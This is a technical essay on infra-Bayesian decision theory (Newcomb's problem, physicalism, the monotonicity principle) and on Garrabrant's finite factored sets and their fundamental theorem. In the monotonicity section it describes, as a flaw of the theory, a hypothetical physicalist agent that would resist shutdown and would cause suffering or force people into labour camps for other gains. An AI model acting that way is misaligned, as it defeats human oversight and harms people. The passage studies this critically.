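The law for repeated Newcomb's problem can be one of many in a learner's hypothesis class, so the learner doesn't have to be certain from the start that it faces a perfect predictor. Under this law, always taking one box guarantees $100 a round. An agent that takes both boxes in a tenth of the rounds averages $90.10, so its regret is $9.90 a round however long it plays. An agent with low regret under this law must therefore take one box in nearly every round.

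### Transparent boxes and pseudocausality

Now suppose that both boxes are transparent. Omega puts $100 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the player would take only that box on seeing it full. A player who would do so always finds the $100. The table compares this policy with one of taking both boxes when the second is full. Under either policy, the player takes both boxes when the second is empty.

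| If the second box is full | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $100 | $1 | $1 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

Here Murphy can make a false prediction that is never tested. If he predicts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw a full box, the second box is empty, so the agent never faces that choice. The most the agent can guarantee is $1, so it can have zero regret whatever it would do with a full box.

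*Pseudocausality* is a condition that excludes such cases. It requires the problem to have a best policy with this property: if another policy agrees with it in every situation that the other policy leads to, the other policy is just as good. The transparent boxes violate this condition. One best policy takes both boxes when the second is empty and only the second when it is full. A player who always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty second box, and so acts as this policy would, but gets $1 instead of $100. Another best policy takes only the second box even when it is empty, and it fails in a similar way.

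The main theorem in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* covers problems that repeat in rounds of fixed length and satisfy pseudocausality. As the agent becomes more patient, the best guarantee under the law approaches the best result any policy could get against the real predictor. If the regret of a family of policies under the law shrinks to zero, its results in the real problem also approach the best possible.

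The proof limits how often Murphy can hurt the agent with a false prediction. If the agent follows a suitable optimal policy, any false prediction that makes it do worse also has at least some fixed chance of leading to a contradiction. If that chance is 10%, the branches that survive 50 such predictions have a total probability of at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Murphy therefore has almost no probability left after a limited number of these predictions, so a patient agent loses little overall.

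The theorem also covers the transparent boxes if a little noise is added. Suppose Omega fills the second box 1% of the time even when it predicts that the player would take both. Always taking both boxes then earns an average of $2 a round, while taking only the full box earns $100. In a single round, Murphy might risk a false prediction, since it has only a 1% chance of leading to a contradiction. But if he does this for 500 rounds, his chance of having avoided a contradiction falls below 1%. In the version with infinite rewards, a 1% chance of Nirvana deters him from the first round.

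### Does the construction only return what was put in?

In a discussion of Matolcsi's work, one critic argued that Nirvana contributes nothing to the solution. Someone first decides which combinations of prediction and action are impossible, then gives them infinite value so that the maximin rule ignores them. Removing them by hand would have the same effect. The critic took the failure with transparent boxes as evidence that the method lacks its own account of counterfactuals.

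Kosoy replied that the newer version doesn't need Nirvana. This hardly answers the objection, because the newer version also removes the contradictory branches by stipulation. Kosoy's main reply was that causal and evidential decision theory assume the agent already knows how the world works, whereas a real agent has to learn it. According to Kosoy, an ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games like Newcomb's problem, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game satisfies pseudocausality.

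The critic is right that the theory doesn't explain why predictions and actions must agree, since whoever writes the law includes that requirement. But the learner still has to act well without knowing in advance that this law holds, and crossing out cases by hand doesn't achieve that. The theorem doesn't give a learning rate. At the time of the exchange, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the general class of laws needed for these problems. An agent could try whole policies using Exp3, but Kosoy dismissed this as blind trial and error.

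Kosoy also leaned towards the view that failing with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor shouldn't count against an agent. For any decision theory, someone can invent a scenario that punishes agents for using it, so comparing theories requires a standard of fairness. Kosoy would include pseudocausality in that standard because a learning agent should discard a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis ruled out, and then it has no reason to follow the plan based on that hypothesis.

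The critic expected learners to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that this could be proved impossible, but didn't have a proof. Without a proof, pseudocausality is a reasonable condition, but it also excludes the case that the theory gets wrong.

The theorem partly answers MIRI's question about counterfactuals. MIRI researchers had developed functional decision theory, which recommends the best policy in all of these examples, including the transparent boxes. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* describes the infra-Bayesian approach as an approximation to functional decision theory that is defined well enough to implement in a learning agent.

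### An agent that looks for itself in the world

In these problems, Omega can run a copy of the agent, but the agent is still outside the environment. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) is an attempt to remove this boundary.

AIXI's hypotheses predict its own observations. The laws of physics can't do this alone, because they describe things like quantum fields and not the pixels of a particular camera. A hypothesis about the pixels also needs *bridge rules*, which locate the agent in the universe and translate between physics and the agent's observations and actions. Kosoy and Appel expect these rules to be more complicated than the laws of physics. This undermines the original reason for preferring simple hypotheses, that the world follows simple laws.

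AIXI's privileged viewpoint also makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. If someone throws a towel over its camera, every pixel goes black. If hypotheses are about pixels, "the laws of physics change when every pixel is black" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, so AIXI has to take it seriously. A physicist would find a law of nature that depended on one camera extremely contrived. AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count that existence as evidence for a theory, as people do with evolution.

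A *physicalist* hypothesis describes the universe without giving any observer a special place. It is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, including programs whose outputs the agent doesn't know. The physical state and the outputs can depend on each other. For example, if a computer runs a program and displays the result, what the screen shows depends on the program's output.

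Kosoy and Appel use this dependence to define which programs the universe runs, through an operation called the *bridge transform*. It compares how the physical world would look if a program output 0 with how it would look if the program output 1. The universe is definitely running the program if the two cases have no possible physical state in common, and it might not be if they look exactly the same. For example, if a lamp is on with probability 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.2 when the output is 0, the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7, the difference between the two.

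The agent can find itself without a bridge rule by applying this test to its own source code. Suppose it is checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers two outputs its program could give when the input is a red room, such as lifting its left hand or lifting its right. If the physical world would look different in the two cases, the universe is running the agent's program on that input, and the agent should expect to see a red room.

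The method needs sets of distributions because, with a single probability distribution, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running. The method also ignores how many copies of a program there are. Kosoy defends this by pointing out that there is no clear boundary between two computers running the same program and one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors.

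The agent chooses a policy by supposing that its program follows each policy in turn and comparing the worst-case losses. Kosoy and Appel apply this supposition only to inputs that follow from the agent's real history. Otherwise the agent would also be responsible for simulated copies with false memories, so it couldn't trust its own memory enough to learn. They called this definition tentative because they had only one result to support it. Kosoy has since argued informally that a physicalist agent would take one box in a simple repeated game with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, though it might still fail in more complicated versions.

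### The monotonicity principle

A physicalist agent's goals are also about programs, specifically which ones the universe runs and what they output. A selfish agent, for example, might want the universe to run its own program with pleasant inputs. If an agent cared directly about paperclips instead, it would need another bridge rule to translate quantum fields into paperclips. Because a physicalist agent's goals are about programs, it values a thing and a perfect simulation of it equally.

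The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. As Kosoy explained to Filan, a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal more programs, perhaps at some level below quantum fields. Murphy is therefore free to add programs.

Suppose an agent assigns a value of −10 to a program that contains a person's suffering and +1 to a program in which a child enjoys an ice cream. The agent can decide whether to run each program, but Murphy can also secretly run either one.

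| Programs the agent runs | Value without Murphy | Worst case with Murphy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −10 |
| Suffering only | −10 | −10 |
| Ice cream only | 1 | −9 |
| Both | −9 | −9 |

Murphy adds the suffering whenever the agent leaves it out, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it. The agent does gain 1 by providing the ice cream, because Murphy never adds that. If the agent can have the ice cream only by also running the suffering, it runs both, even though by its own values this is worse than running neither.

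Kosoy and Appel showed that, whatever values someone gives the agent, it behaves as if running another program could never make things worse. They call this the *monotonicity principle*. The agent acts as if no event had negative value. A selfish agent treats its own death as the worst possible outcome, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and it never treats another copy of itself as a bad thing.

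Most people can imagine lives or worlds that are worse than nothing, and Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that this conflicts with the principle. They thought the most plausible explanation was that ideal physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't ideal physicalists. Another possibility was that the theory is wrong. Preventing Murphy from adding programs would avoid the principle, but the theory would then no longer work properly when the agent moved to a more detailed description of the universe, which they expected to interfere with learning. They also suggested that someone who seems to prefer death to suffering might actually be unsure that death is the end. The last option was to accept the principle and its consequences. About a year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict the strongest objection to physicalism and knew of no solution that didn't require accepting something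 strange.

Matolcsi argues that the problem also arises outside physicalism. Suppose the total badness of identical copies of the same suffering grows more slowly than the number of copies, for example as its square root. An infra-Bayesian agent expects the worst wherever its laws leave Murphy free, so it may assume that a trillion copies of any suffering it could cause already exist, perhaps inside quarks. One more copy then adds only about half a millionth of the badness of the first. The agent makes no such assumption about ice creams, because Murphy wouldn't provide them, so it will cause the suffering in exchange for an ice cream.

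Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's laws allow anything to be simulated somewhere. An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent could learn a law that rules out the hidden copies, and it would then have a reason to prevent suffering. This is a good answer for infra-Bayesianism in general, although whether the agent behaves decently then depends on whether it has the right laws. The answer doesn't work for infra-Bayesian physicalism, which assumes that anything can be simulated somewhere. Kosoy conjectures that this assumption is important for learning, but nobody knows whether it is necessary.

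Kosoy has also suggested that a physicalist agent might not create much suffering if the universe is finite, because it could use the same resources to create happiness instead. Matolcsi finds this too weak to rely on, because the agent could still force people into labour camps for a while if this helped it spread happiness through more of the universe later.

### What is proved about physicalism

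The proofs in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* mostly concern the bridge transform for finite sets of programs and physical states. Kosoy and Appel proved that the transform always exists and preserves everything in the original hypothesis. Making the hypothesis more precise, or the description of the physical world more detailed, never makes the result vaguer about which programs are running. A small change in the hypothesis also causes only a small change in the result, though this can fail when the sets are infinite.

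None of these results shows that a physicalist agent would learn or act well. Kosoy and Appel had no regret bounds, and Kosoy told Filan only that some very simple ones looked provable. For example, an agent that can find out which universe it is in through a harmless experiment should do about as well as if it had known from the start. A year after publication, Kosoy had worked mainly on bandits and reported little progress on the open problems of physicalism. Kosoy also sketched a physicalist hypothesis for quantum mechanics and believed it reproduced the usual predictions, but had written out the details only for simple cases.

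*Physicalist Superimitation*, originally called PreDCA, is Kosoy's proposal for using physicalism to align an AI. The AI would look for its user among the programs that the universe runs, infer the user's goals and pursue them. Kosoy and Appel's paper defines a measure that could help, of how intelligently a program pursues a given goal. It compares the program with policies drawn at random. A program scores 10 bits if only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well.

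That measure is well defined, but this doesn't show that an AI could work out what a person wants. A conjecture about inferring an agent's goals has since turned out to be false. Kosoy called the proposal an informal demonstration of what physicalism could offer, and no one has proved that an AI built this way would be safe. Matolcsi chose not to study the proposal in depth because it would give control of the world to an agent that obeys the monotonicity principle.

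## What are finite factored sets, and what is their main theorem?

Infra-Bayesianism concerns how an agent should act when its description of the world is incomplete. Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets concern the more basic question of what it means for one feature of the world to depend on another or to come before it. An agent that is part of the world needs a notion like this to work out what its choice can affect.

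The standard account comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who showed that statistics can sometimes reveal causes. His method takes a list of variables and the probabilities of their joint values, and looks for a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the graph rain → wet path → fall, rain and falls are independent once we know whether the path is wet. A test called *d-separation* identifies such independences from the graph. Two variables are d-separated given a third exactly when they are independent given the third in every probability distribution that fits the graph.

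Garrabrant (2021) pointed out in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that the results of Pearl's method depend heavily on the list of variables, which the method takes as given. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, has divided the situation into the wrong variables. One remedy is to start with only a set of possible worlds and consider every variable that can be defined on it, but many of those variables determine one another, and causal graphs handle such variables badly.

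*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example like the following. Several thermometers give readings, and a display shows their average plus a random error. Once we know the average, the separate readings give no further information about the display. Once we know the readings, the average gives no further information either, because the readings fix the average. Yet the display depends on the readings and the average taken together. In any graph, d-separation obeys a rule called intersection, under which the first two facts would rule out this dependence. So no graph has d-separations that match these independences exactly.

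### Partitions, factors and histories

A *partition* divides the possible worlds into non-overlapping parts. It plays the role of a variable whose value is the part that contains the actual world. For example, the four worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11 can be partitioned by their first bit (X), by their second bit (Y), or by whether the two bits differ (Z).

A *factorization* is a set of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that picking one part from each always fixes exactly one world. X and Y form a factorization, because choosing a value for each bit picks out one world. X, Y and Z together don't, because no world has two bits that are both 0 and also differ. A *finite factored set* is a finite set of worlds with a chosen factorization, and the partitions are its *factors*.

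A set of worlds usually has several factorizations. Our four worlds have four: X with Y, X with Z, Y with Z, and a single factor that puts each world in its own part. Multiplying the numbers of parts in the factors gives the number of worlds, so a set of seven worlds has only the single-factor factorization, because seven is prime. A set of eight has 1,681 factorizations, and a set of twelve has more than 13 million.

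The *history* of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines it. This definition needs a proof that there is always one smallest set, because two different sets of factors might each determine a partition without any smaller set doing so. Garrabrant's proof supposes that two sets of factors, C and D, each determine the partition. If we start from any world and change the factors outside D to match some other world, we stay in the same part of the partition, because D determines the part. If we then change the factors outside C to match that other world, we still stay in the same part, because C determines it too. We have now changed every factor except those that C and D share, so the shared factors determine the partition by themselves.

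The table gives the histories in our example for two of the possible factorizations.

| Partition | Parts | History if the factors are X and Y | History if the factors are X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (first bit) | {00, 01} and {10, 11} | X | X |
| Y (second bit) | {00, 10} and {01, 11} | Y | X, Z |
| Z (whether they differ) | {00, 11} and {01, 10} | X, Y | Z |

Two partitions are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. One partition comes *before* another if every factor in its history is also in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history also contains at least one more factor. When X and Y are the factors, they are orthogonal, neither comes before the other, and each comes strictly before Z.

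With X and Z as factors, the order changes and X comes before Y. The time order therefore depends on the factorization and not on the worlds alone. Garrabrant hopes to find the right factorization from observed frequencies.

"Time" here means something like order of derivation. The sum of two dice comes after each die, even if both dice land at the same instant. Garrabrant defends the name partly by showing that the order can be defined without histories. A comes before B exactly when every partition orthogonal to B is also orthogonal to A. The more factors a partition depends on, the fewer partitions are orthogonal to it.

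### Independence by coincidence

From here on, the factors in our example are X and Y. Suppose two fair coins set the bits. Then X and Z are independent, because the bits differ with probability 1/2 whatever the first bit is. But X and Z are not orthogonal, because the first bit belongs to both histories.

The independence depends on the second coin being exactly fair. If that coin gives a 1 with probability 0.6, the bits differ with probability 0.6 when the first bit is 0 and 0.4 when it is 1, so the first bit is evidence about Z. But X and Y stay independent however biased the coins are, as long as neither coin affects the other. Orthogonality is meant to capture independence like that of X and Y, which comes from the structure rather than the coins' probabilities.

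### Conditioning can link factors

Conditional independence requires a stricter definition of history than the smallest set of factors that determines a partition. Suppose we learn that the two bits are equal, which leaves the worlds 00 and 11. The first bit still determines X and the second still determines Y, so under the simpler definition X and Y would have separate histories and count as orthogonal, even though each bit now determines the other.

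Garrabrant therefore adds a condition. Let E be the set of worlds that remain after we learn something. A set of factors *generates* a partition within E if it satisfies two requirements:

1. Among the worlds in E, these factors determine the partition.
2. If we take any two worlds in E and combine the first world's values for these factors with the second world's values for all the others, the result is also in E.

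The history of a partition given E is the smallest set of factors that generates it. In the example, combining the first bit of 00 with the second bit of 11 gives 01, which is not in E, so the first bit alone fails the second requirement. The history of X given equal bits therefore contains both factors. So does the history of Y, which means X and Y are not orthogonal given equal bits.

If we learn instead that the second bit is 0, the remaining worlds are 00 and 10, and any mixture of these two worlds is also one of them. The history of X is then just X. The history of Y is empty, because Y has only one possible value left. The history of Z is also just X, because Z now repeats the first bit.

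Two partitions A and B are *conditionally orthogonal* given a partition W if, for every part of W, the histories of A and B given that part share no factor.

This definition reproduces all three facts about the thermometers that no graph could match, provided that the readings and errors can take only finitely many values. The factors are the separate readings and the display's random error. Given the average, the history of the readings contains only reading factors, and the history of the display contains only the error. Given the readings, the average has one possible value, so its history is empty. With nothing given, the display's history contains every factor.

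### The fundamental theorem

The *fundamental theorem of finite factored sets* connects these histories with probability. Let A, B and W be partitions in a finite factored set. Then A and B are conditionally orthogonal given W if and only if

*P*(*a* ∩ *w*) × *P*(*b* ∩ *w*) = *P*(*a* ∩ *b* ∩ *w*) × *P*(*w*)

for all parts *a* of A, *b* of B and *w* of W, and for every probability distribution *P* under which the factors are independent. Here *a* ∩ *w* is the set of worlds that are in both *a* and *w*. The equation is the usual definition of conditional independence, written without division so that it still makes sense when *P*(*w*) is zero.

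One direction of the theorem is unsurprising. If two partitions depend on separate factors, and learning W doesn't link those factors, no choice of probabilities can make the partitions dependent given W. The other direction is stronger. If the partitions' histories given W overlap, some choice of probabilities for the factors makes the partitions dependent given W, even if other choices make them independent.

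The theorem solves a well-posed problem, since even someone who thinks histories have nothing to do with time can check the answer.

### The proof

Garrabrant proves the theorem by turning sets of worlds into polynomials. Give each part of each factor its own symbol, so that *x*₀ and *x*₁ stand for the two values of the first bit, and *y*₀ and *y*₁ for those of the second. The world 01 becomes the product *x*₀*y*₁. The *characteristic polynomial* *Q*(E) of a set E is the sum of the products for its worlds. In our example:

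*Q*(all worlds) = *x*₀*y*₀ + *x*₀*y*₁ + *x*₁*y*₀ + *x*₁*y*₁ = (*x*₀ + *x*₁)(*y*₀ + *y*₁)

*Q*(first bit is 0) = *x*₀*y*₀ + *x*₀*y*₁ = *x*₀(*y*₀ + *y*₁)

*Q*(bits are equal) = *x*₀*y*₀ + *x*₁*y*₁

If we replace each symbol with the probability of its part, *Q*(E) becomes the probability of E.

The first two polynomials split into one piece for each bit, but the third doesn't split. The pieces of a set E's polynomial correspond exactly to the groups of factors that we can mix freely without leaving E. When the bits are equal, the factors form a single group, so the polynomial is irreducible, meaning it isn't a product of simpler ones.

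The proof then shows that conditional orthogonality is equivalent to an identity between polynomials, which must hold for all parts *a*, *b* and *w*:

*Q*(*a* ∩ *w*) × *Q*(*b* ∩ *w*) = *Q*(*a* ∩ *b* ∩ *w*) × *Q*(*w*).

Suppose first that A and B are conditionally orthogonal given W. Let C be the history of A given *w*. Within *w*, any values that the factors in C take can be combined with any values that the remaining factors take, so *Q*(*w*) is a piece for C times a piece for the remaining factors. Restricting *w* to the worlds in *a* changes only the first piece, and restricting it to those in *b* changes only the second. Both sides of the identity are therefore the product of the same four pieces, namely the first and second pieces, each with and without its restriction. Replacing the symbols with probabilities gives the equation in the theorem, which proves the easy direction.

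For the hard direction, suppose the equation holds for every distribution that makes the factors independent. We can turn any positive numbers for the symbols into such a distribution by dividing each factor's numbers by their total. This rescales both sides of the polynomial identity equally, so the two sides agree for all positive numbers. Polynomials that agree for all positive numbers are the same polynomial, so the identity holds.

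The remaining step is to show that the identity implies separate histories. Suppose the histories of A and B given *w* both contain some factor *f*. Let *p* be the irreducible piece of *Q*(*w*) that contains the symbols of *f*. By the identity, *p* divides *Q*(*a* ∩ *w*) × *Q*(*b* ∩ *w*) for every *a* and *b*. An irreducible polynomial that divides a product of two polynomials must divide one of them, just as a prime number that divides 6 × 35 must divide 6 or 35. So *p* either divides *Q*(*a* ∩ *w*) for every *a* or divides *Q*(*b* ∩ *w*) for every *b*, since otherwise we could pick an *a* and a *b* for which it divides neither.

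If *p* divides *Q*(*a* ∩ *w*) for every *a*, then the factors in *f*'s group can take any combination of values that *w* allows without changing which part of A the world is in. The other factors are therefore enough to determine A within *w*, so *f* isn't in A's history, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for B.

In our example, the method also shows exactly where the coincidence between X and Z comes from. Take *a* to be "first bit is 0" and *b* to be "bits are equal", with nothing given. The left side of the identity minus the right side is

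*x*₀*x*₁(*y*₀ + *y*₁)(*y*₁ − *y*₀).

This isn't the zero polynomial, so X and Z are not orthogonal. But it is zero when *y*₀ = *y*₁, meaning the second coin is fair. Otherwise, it is zero only when the first bit is certain.

### Which rules of independence carry over

Statisticians often reason about conditional independence with a few general rules. Garrabrant proved that conditional orthogonality obeys the five rules in the table, where ⊥ means "is orthogonal to" and (B, D) is the partition that records both B and D.

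| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | A ⊥ B given W | B ⊥ A given W |
| Decomposition | A ⊥ (B, D) given W | A ⊥ B given W, and A ⊥ D given W |
| Weak union | A ⊥ (B, D) given W | A ⊥ B given (W, D) |
| Contraction | A ⊥ B given W, and A ⊥ D given (W, B) | A ⊥ (B, D) given W |
| Composition | A ⊥ B given W, and A ⊥ D given W | A ⊥ (B, D) given W |

The first four are the *semigraphoid* rules, which ordinary probabilistic independence also obeys. These rules are usually stated only for sets of variables that don't overlap. Garrabrant's version applies to any partitions, and the same partition may appear more than once. For example, A is orthogonal to itself given W exactly when W determines A, so one variable being a function of another is a special case of orthogonality.

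Composition is different because ordinary independence doesn't always satisfy it. With two fair coins, X is independent of Y and of Z, but Y and Z together determine X. Orthogonality always satisfies composition because the history of (B, D) is the union of the histories of B and D.

No factored set has orthogonality relations that match all the independences among four equally likely worlds. Garrabrant calls this a major obstacle to using factored sets with logical induction, because such sets of four probably occur often in logical induction. Logical induction is an earlier method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims.

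Causal graphs are a special case of factored sets. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to build a factored set from any causal graph, with one partition per variable, so that orthogonality between partitions agrees with d-separation. Pearl's theorem about d-separation then follows from theirs. We can recover the whole graph from d-separation and the containment of one history in another, which shows which variables are ancestors of which, even though the factored set doesn't mark direct causes as a graph's arrows do.

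### What happens with infinite sets

Many quantities, such as temperature, can take infinitely many values. Garrabrant conjectured in 2021 that the theorem would extend to infinite sets with finitely many factors, but did not expect it to hold for sets with infinitely many factors.

The reason was an example with infinitely many coins. Let A record whether every coin lands tails and B whether every coin lands heads. Each seems to depend on all the coins, so they shouldn't be orthogonal. But if the coins are independent, at least one of these two events has probability zero, whatever the coins' biases. An event with probability zero is independent of every other event, so A and B are independent under every allowed distribution without being orthogonal.

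Another example is whether the number of heads is finite. Changing finitely many coins never changes the answer, so if the history is defined as the intersection of all the generating sets, it is empty, even though both answers are possible.

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) removes these difficulties by fixing a reference distribution under which the factors are independent. The theory then covers only distributions that make the factors independent and give probability zero to the same events as the reference. It also ignores differences that have probability zero. In the first example, at least one of the two events has probability zero under any reference distribution, so its history is empty and A and B are orthogonal. In the second example, Kolmogorov's zero–one law implies that if the coins are independent, the number of heads is finite with probability either 0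 or 1, so an empty history is correct.

Conditioning also needs a new definition, because any exact value of a continuous quantity usually has probability zero. Mayer defines the history of A given W as a set of factors that can vary with the value of W. He defines it for all values at once, except for a collection with total probability zero. With these changes, Mayer proved the theorem for any number of factors with any number of values. If the factors determine A, B and W, then A and B are independent given W under every allowed distribution if and only if their histories given W are almost surely disjoint.

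The method of factoring characteristic polynomials no longer works here. Mayer instead calls a factor *irrelevant* to A if changing that factor's distribution alone never changes the probabilities of A. Suppose *P* and *Q* are distributions that differ only in one factor, and let *R* be their average. The factors are independent under *R* too. If events *a* and *b* are independent under all three distributions, a few lines of algebra give

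(*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)) × (*P*(*b*) − *Q*(*b*)) = 0.

So this change to the factor affects the probability of *a* or that of *b*, but not both. Mayer then showed that if changing a factor can ever affect *a*, almost any such change does, so a factor that matters to A can never matter to B. The same argument works given W. The last step is to prove that the history consists of exactly the factors that aren't irrelevant.

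The simple mixing test for whether conditioning links factors doesn't survive the move to infinite sets. Mayer's counterexample has only two factors, each of which picks a point on one of two lines of length 1. Call the lines red and blue. In one version, learning W gives two numbers, *r* and *s*, and leaves two possibilities for each factor:

- The first factor is at *r* on its red line or at *r* + *s*/2 on its blue line.
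- The second factor is at *s* on its red line or at *s* + *r*/2 on its blue line.

All four combinations are possible, so we can mix these worlds freely, and in a finite set the two factors would be orthogonal given W. But suppose each factor picks its point uniformly. To find probabilities given an exact pair (*r*, *s*), we take a small square of pairs around it and let the square shrink. The worlds with at least one red point fill three regions, each with the same area as the square. The worlds with two blue points fill a region only three-quarters as large, because the formulas for the blue points reduce the square's area as well as slanting it.

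Two blue points are therefore less likely than any other combination. The second point is red with probability 1/2 if the first is red, and 4/7 if the first is blue. So the two factors are dependent given W, although the mixing test showed no link between them.

Mayer replaces the test with a direct requirement that the factors in the set be independent of all the others given W, which only needs to be checked under the reference distribution. The counterexample also shows why the theory needs a reference distribution. A distribution that puts probability 1/4 on each of the four worlds left by one value of W makes the factors independent given W, but no single definition of history can agree with both this distribution and the uniform one. Mayer conjectures that a more general history, which assigns factors to events instead of worlds, would work for every distribution that makes the factors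 independent.

Mayer's work also addresses whether the definition of history is arbitrary, the kind of question reviewers raised about MIRI's earlier papers. Mayer lists four requirements, including that disjoint histories must match independence under all allowed distributions and that a more detailed variable can't have a smaller history. The history is the largest object that meets all four, so someone who starts from independent factors has little freedom to define it differently.

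Mayer's theorem includes the finite theorem as a special case and has a largely different proof, which makes it a useful check. Mayer submitted a version of the work as a master's thesis at the University of Bonn, but is not a complete outsider, being one of Garrabrant's co-authors on *Factored space models*.

### Counterfactuals and observations

Garrabrant also uses factored sets to define when a counterfactual makes sense. If the first bit of the world 00 were 1, the world would be 10, because we change one factor and leave the other alone. If the two bits of 00 differed, the world could be 01 or 10. Garrabrant calls a partition *counterfactable* if fixing its value fixes every factor in its history, which is true of X but not of Z.

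The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Many combinations of thermometer readings have an average of 20 degrees, so the average isn't counterfactable. But the readings are orthogonal to the display given the average, so someone who cares only about the display can ask what it would show if the average were 20 without choosing a combination.

Observation has a similar definition. An agent can safely assume that an event has happened if its choice is orthogonal to the event and, if the event hasn't happened, to everything the agent cares about. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can't treat the contents of the boxes as an observation because they depend on its choice. In counterfactual mugging, it can't treat heads as an observation because its choice also affects what it would receive after tails.

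These definitions are exact, but they apply only after someone has chosen the worlds and the factors. Soares's example of two copies of one program playing the prisoner's dilemma is harder to model, because the program has only one possible output. A factored set would need worlds in which that output varies, and some of those worlds would be logically impossible. Garrabrant thought factored sets were closer than graphs to handling dependence between logical facts, but "still far from ready".

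## Can finite factored sets recover time order from data?

The fundamental theorem identifies the independences that a given factored set must produce. To infer time order from data, we work in the other direction, starting with how often each outcome occurs, finding which partitions are independent, and asking which factored sets could have produced those independences. Usually many could, so Garrabrant counts a time order as inferred only if it holds in all of them.

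### Models with hidden worlds

The observer starts with a set of outcomes and two lists, one of partitions that are orthogonal and one of partitions that aren't. A *model* is a factored set with a rule that gives the outcome the observer would see in each of its worlds. The observer can infer that X comes before Y if X's history is strictly contained in Y's in every model that agrees with both lists.

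A model may have more worlds than the observer can tell apart. Suppose someone tosses two coins and reports only the number of heads. The real process has four worlds and two factors, one for each coin. But there are only three possible reports, and a set of three has only one factorization, which has a single factor.

Rohin Shah's 2021 summary of the theory in the *Alignment Newsletter* uses the example of rain and a wet pavement. There are eight possible worlds, given by three yes-or-no factors: whether it rains, whether the pavement gets wet if it rains, and whether it gets wet if it doesn't rain. Someone who sees only the weather and the pavement can distinguish only four cases, because they can't see what the pavement would have done in the other weather.

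### Inferring order from two bits

Suppose that two bits have these frequencies:

| | Second bit is 0 | Second bit is 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit is 0 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| First bit is 1 | 81% | 9% | 90% |
| Total | 82% | 18% | 100% |

As before, X is the first bit, Y is the second, and Z is whether they differ. X and Y are dependent, because both bits are 0 in 1% of cases, and independence would require 8.2%. But X and Z are independent, because the bits differ 90% of the time whether the first bit is 0 (9 of 10 percentage points) or 1 (81 of 90).

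Garrabrant's argument treats this independence as orthogonality and then needs only a few steps:

1. X and Z are orthogonal, so their histories share no factor.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in Y's history or Z's. None is in Z's, so they are all in Y's.
3. In the same way, X and Y together determine Z, so every factor in Z's history is in Y's.
4. Z varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so X comes strictly before Y.

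The reverse order is impossible. If Y came before X, X's history would contain all of Y's and therefore all of Z's. But the histories of X and Z share no factors, so Z's history would be empty and Z could never vary. The simplest model that fits has two factors, the first bit and an independent process that flips it 90% of the time to produce the second bit.

Pearl's method, applied to X and Y alone, would show that they are dependent but not which comes first. X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or something else might cause both. Garrabrant replies that Z is just as good a variable as the two bits. Pearl's method would give a similar answer if we supplied Z as a third variable, because X and Z are independent until we learn Y, which calls for arrows from X and Z into Y. Factored sets have the advantage that nobody has to think of supplying Z. With a graph, we can't simply include every possible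 variable, as the thermometers showed.

The two-bit inference also had a precedent. Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens listed the frequencies that various causal structures can produce for two bits in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015). By their test, if the second bit is the first with an independent chance of being flipped, then

*P*(00) × *P*(10) = *P*(01) × *P*(11).

Both sides are 0.0081 in our table. The test for the reverse direction, *P*(00) × *P*(01) = *P*(10) × *P*(11), fails badly, with 0.0009 on one side and 0.0729 on the other. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this work and note that it covers only two binary variables, whereas their theory covers any number of discrete variables.

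### A chain of three bits

Garrabrant's other worked example adds a third bit, T, which usually copies the second bit, Y. But T is 1 in 10% of cases where Y is 0, and it is 0 in 30% of cases where Y is 1. X and T are then dependent, but they are independent given Y.

Pearl's method can't find the direction of this chain from the three bits, because the influence might run from X through Y to T, from T through Y to X, or from Y to both. With factored sets, X comes before Y by the argument above. Y comes before T because Y depends on two separate factors, which become linked once we know Y. T depends on at least one of these factors, but is independent of each once we know Y. T must therefore depend on them only through Y, so T's history contains all of Y's history.

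Garrabrant's model for this example has 12 worlds, although an observer can distinguish only eight. Its third factor has three values, which set T to 0, set it to 1, or make it copy Y. When Y and T are both 0, nobody can tell whether T was copied or set. A reader of *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant's series of posts on the theory, found that eight worlds can satisfy the same lists if the third factor is whether the last two bits agree. T would then have to differ from Y at the same rate whether Y is 0 or 1.

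### Ruling out coincidences

A different process could produce the same two-bit table. Suppose this process picks the second bit first and makes it 0 with probability 82%. If it is 0, the first bit is 0 with probability 1/82. If it is 1, the first bit is 0 with probability 1/2. Y then comes before X, and X and Z are independent only because of these particular probabilities. If the second bit were 0 only 70% of the time, the bits would differ in about 95% of cases where the first bit is 0 and 82% of cases where it is 1.

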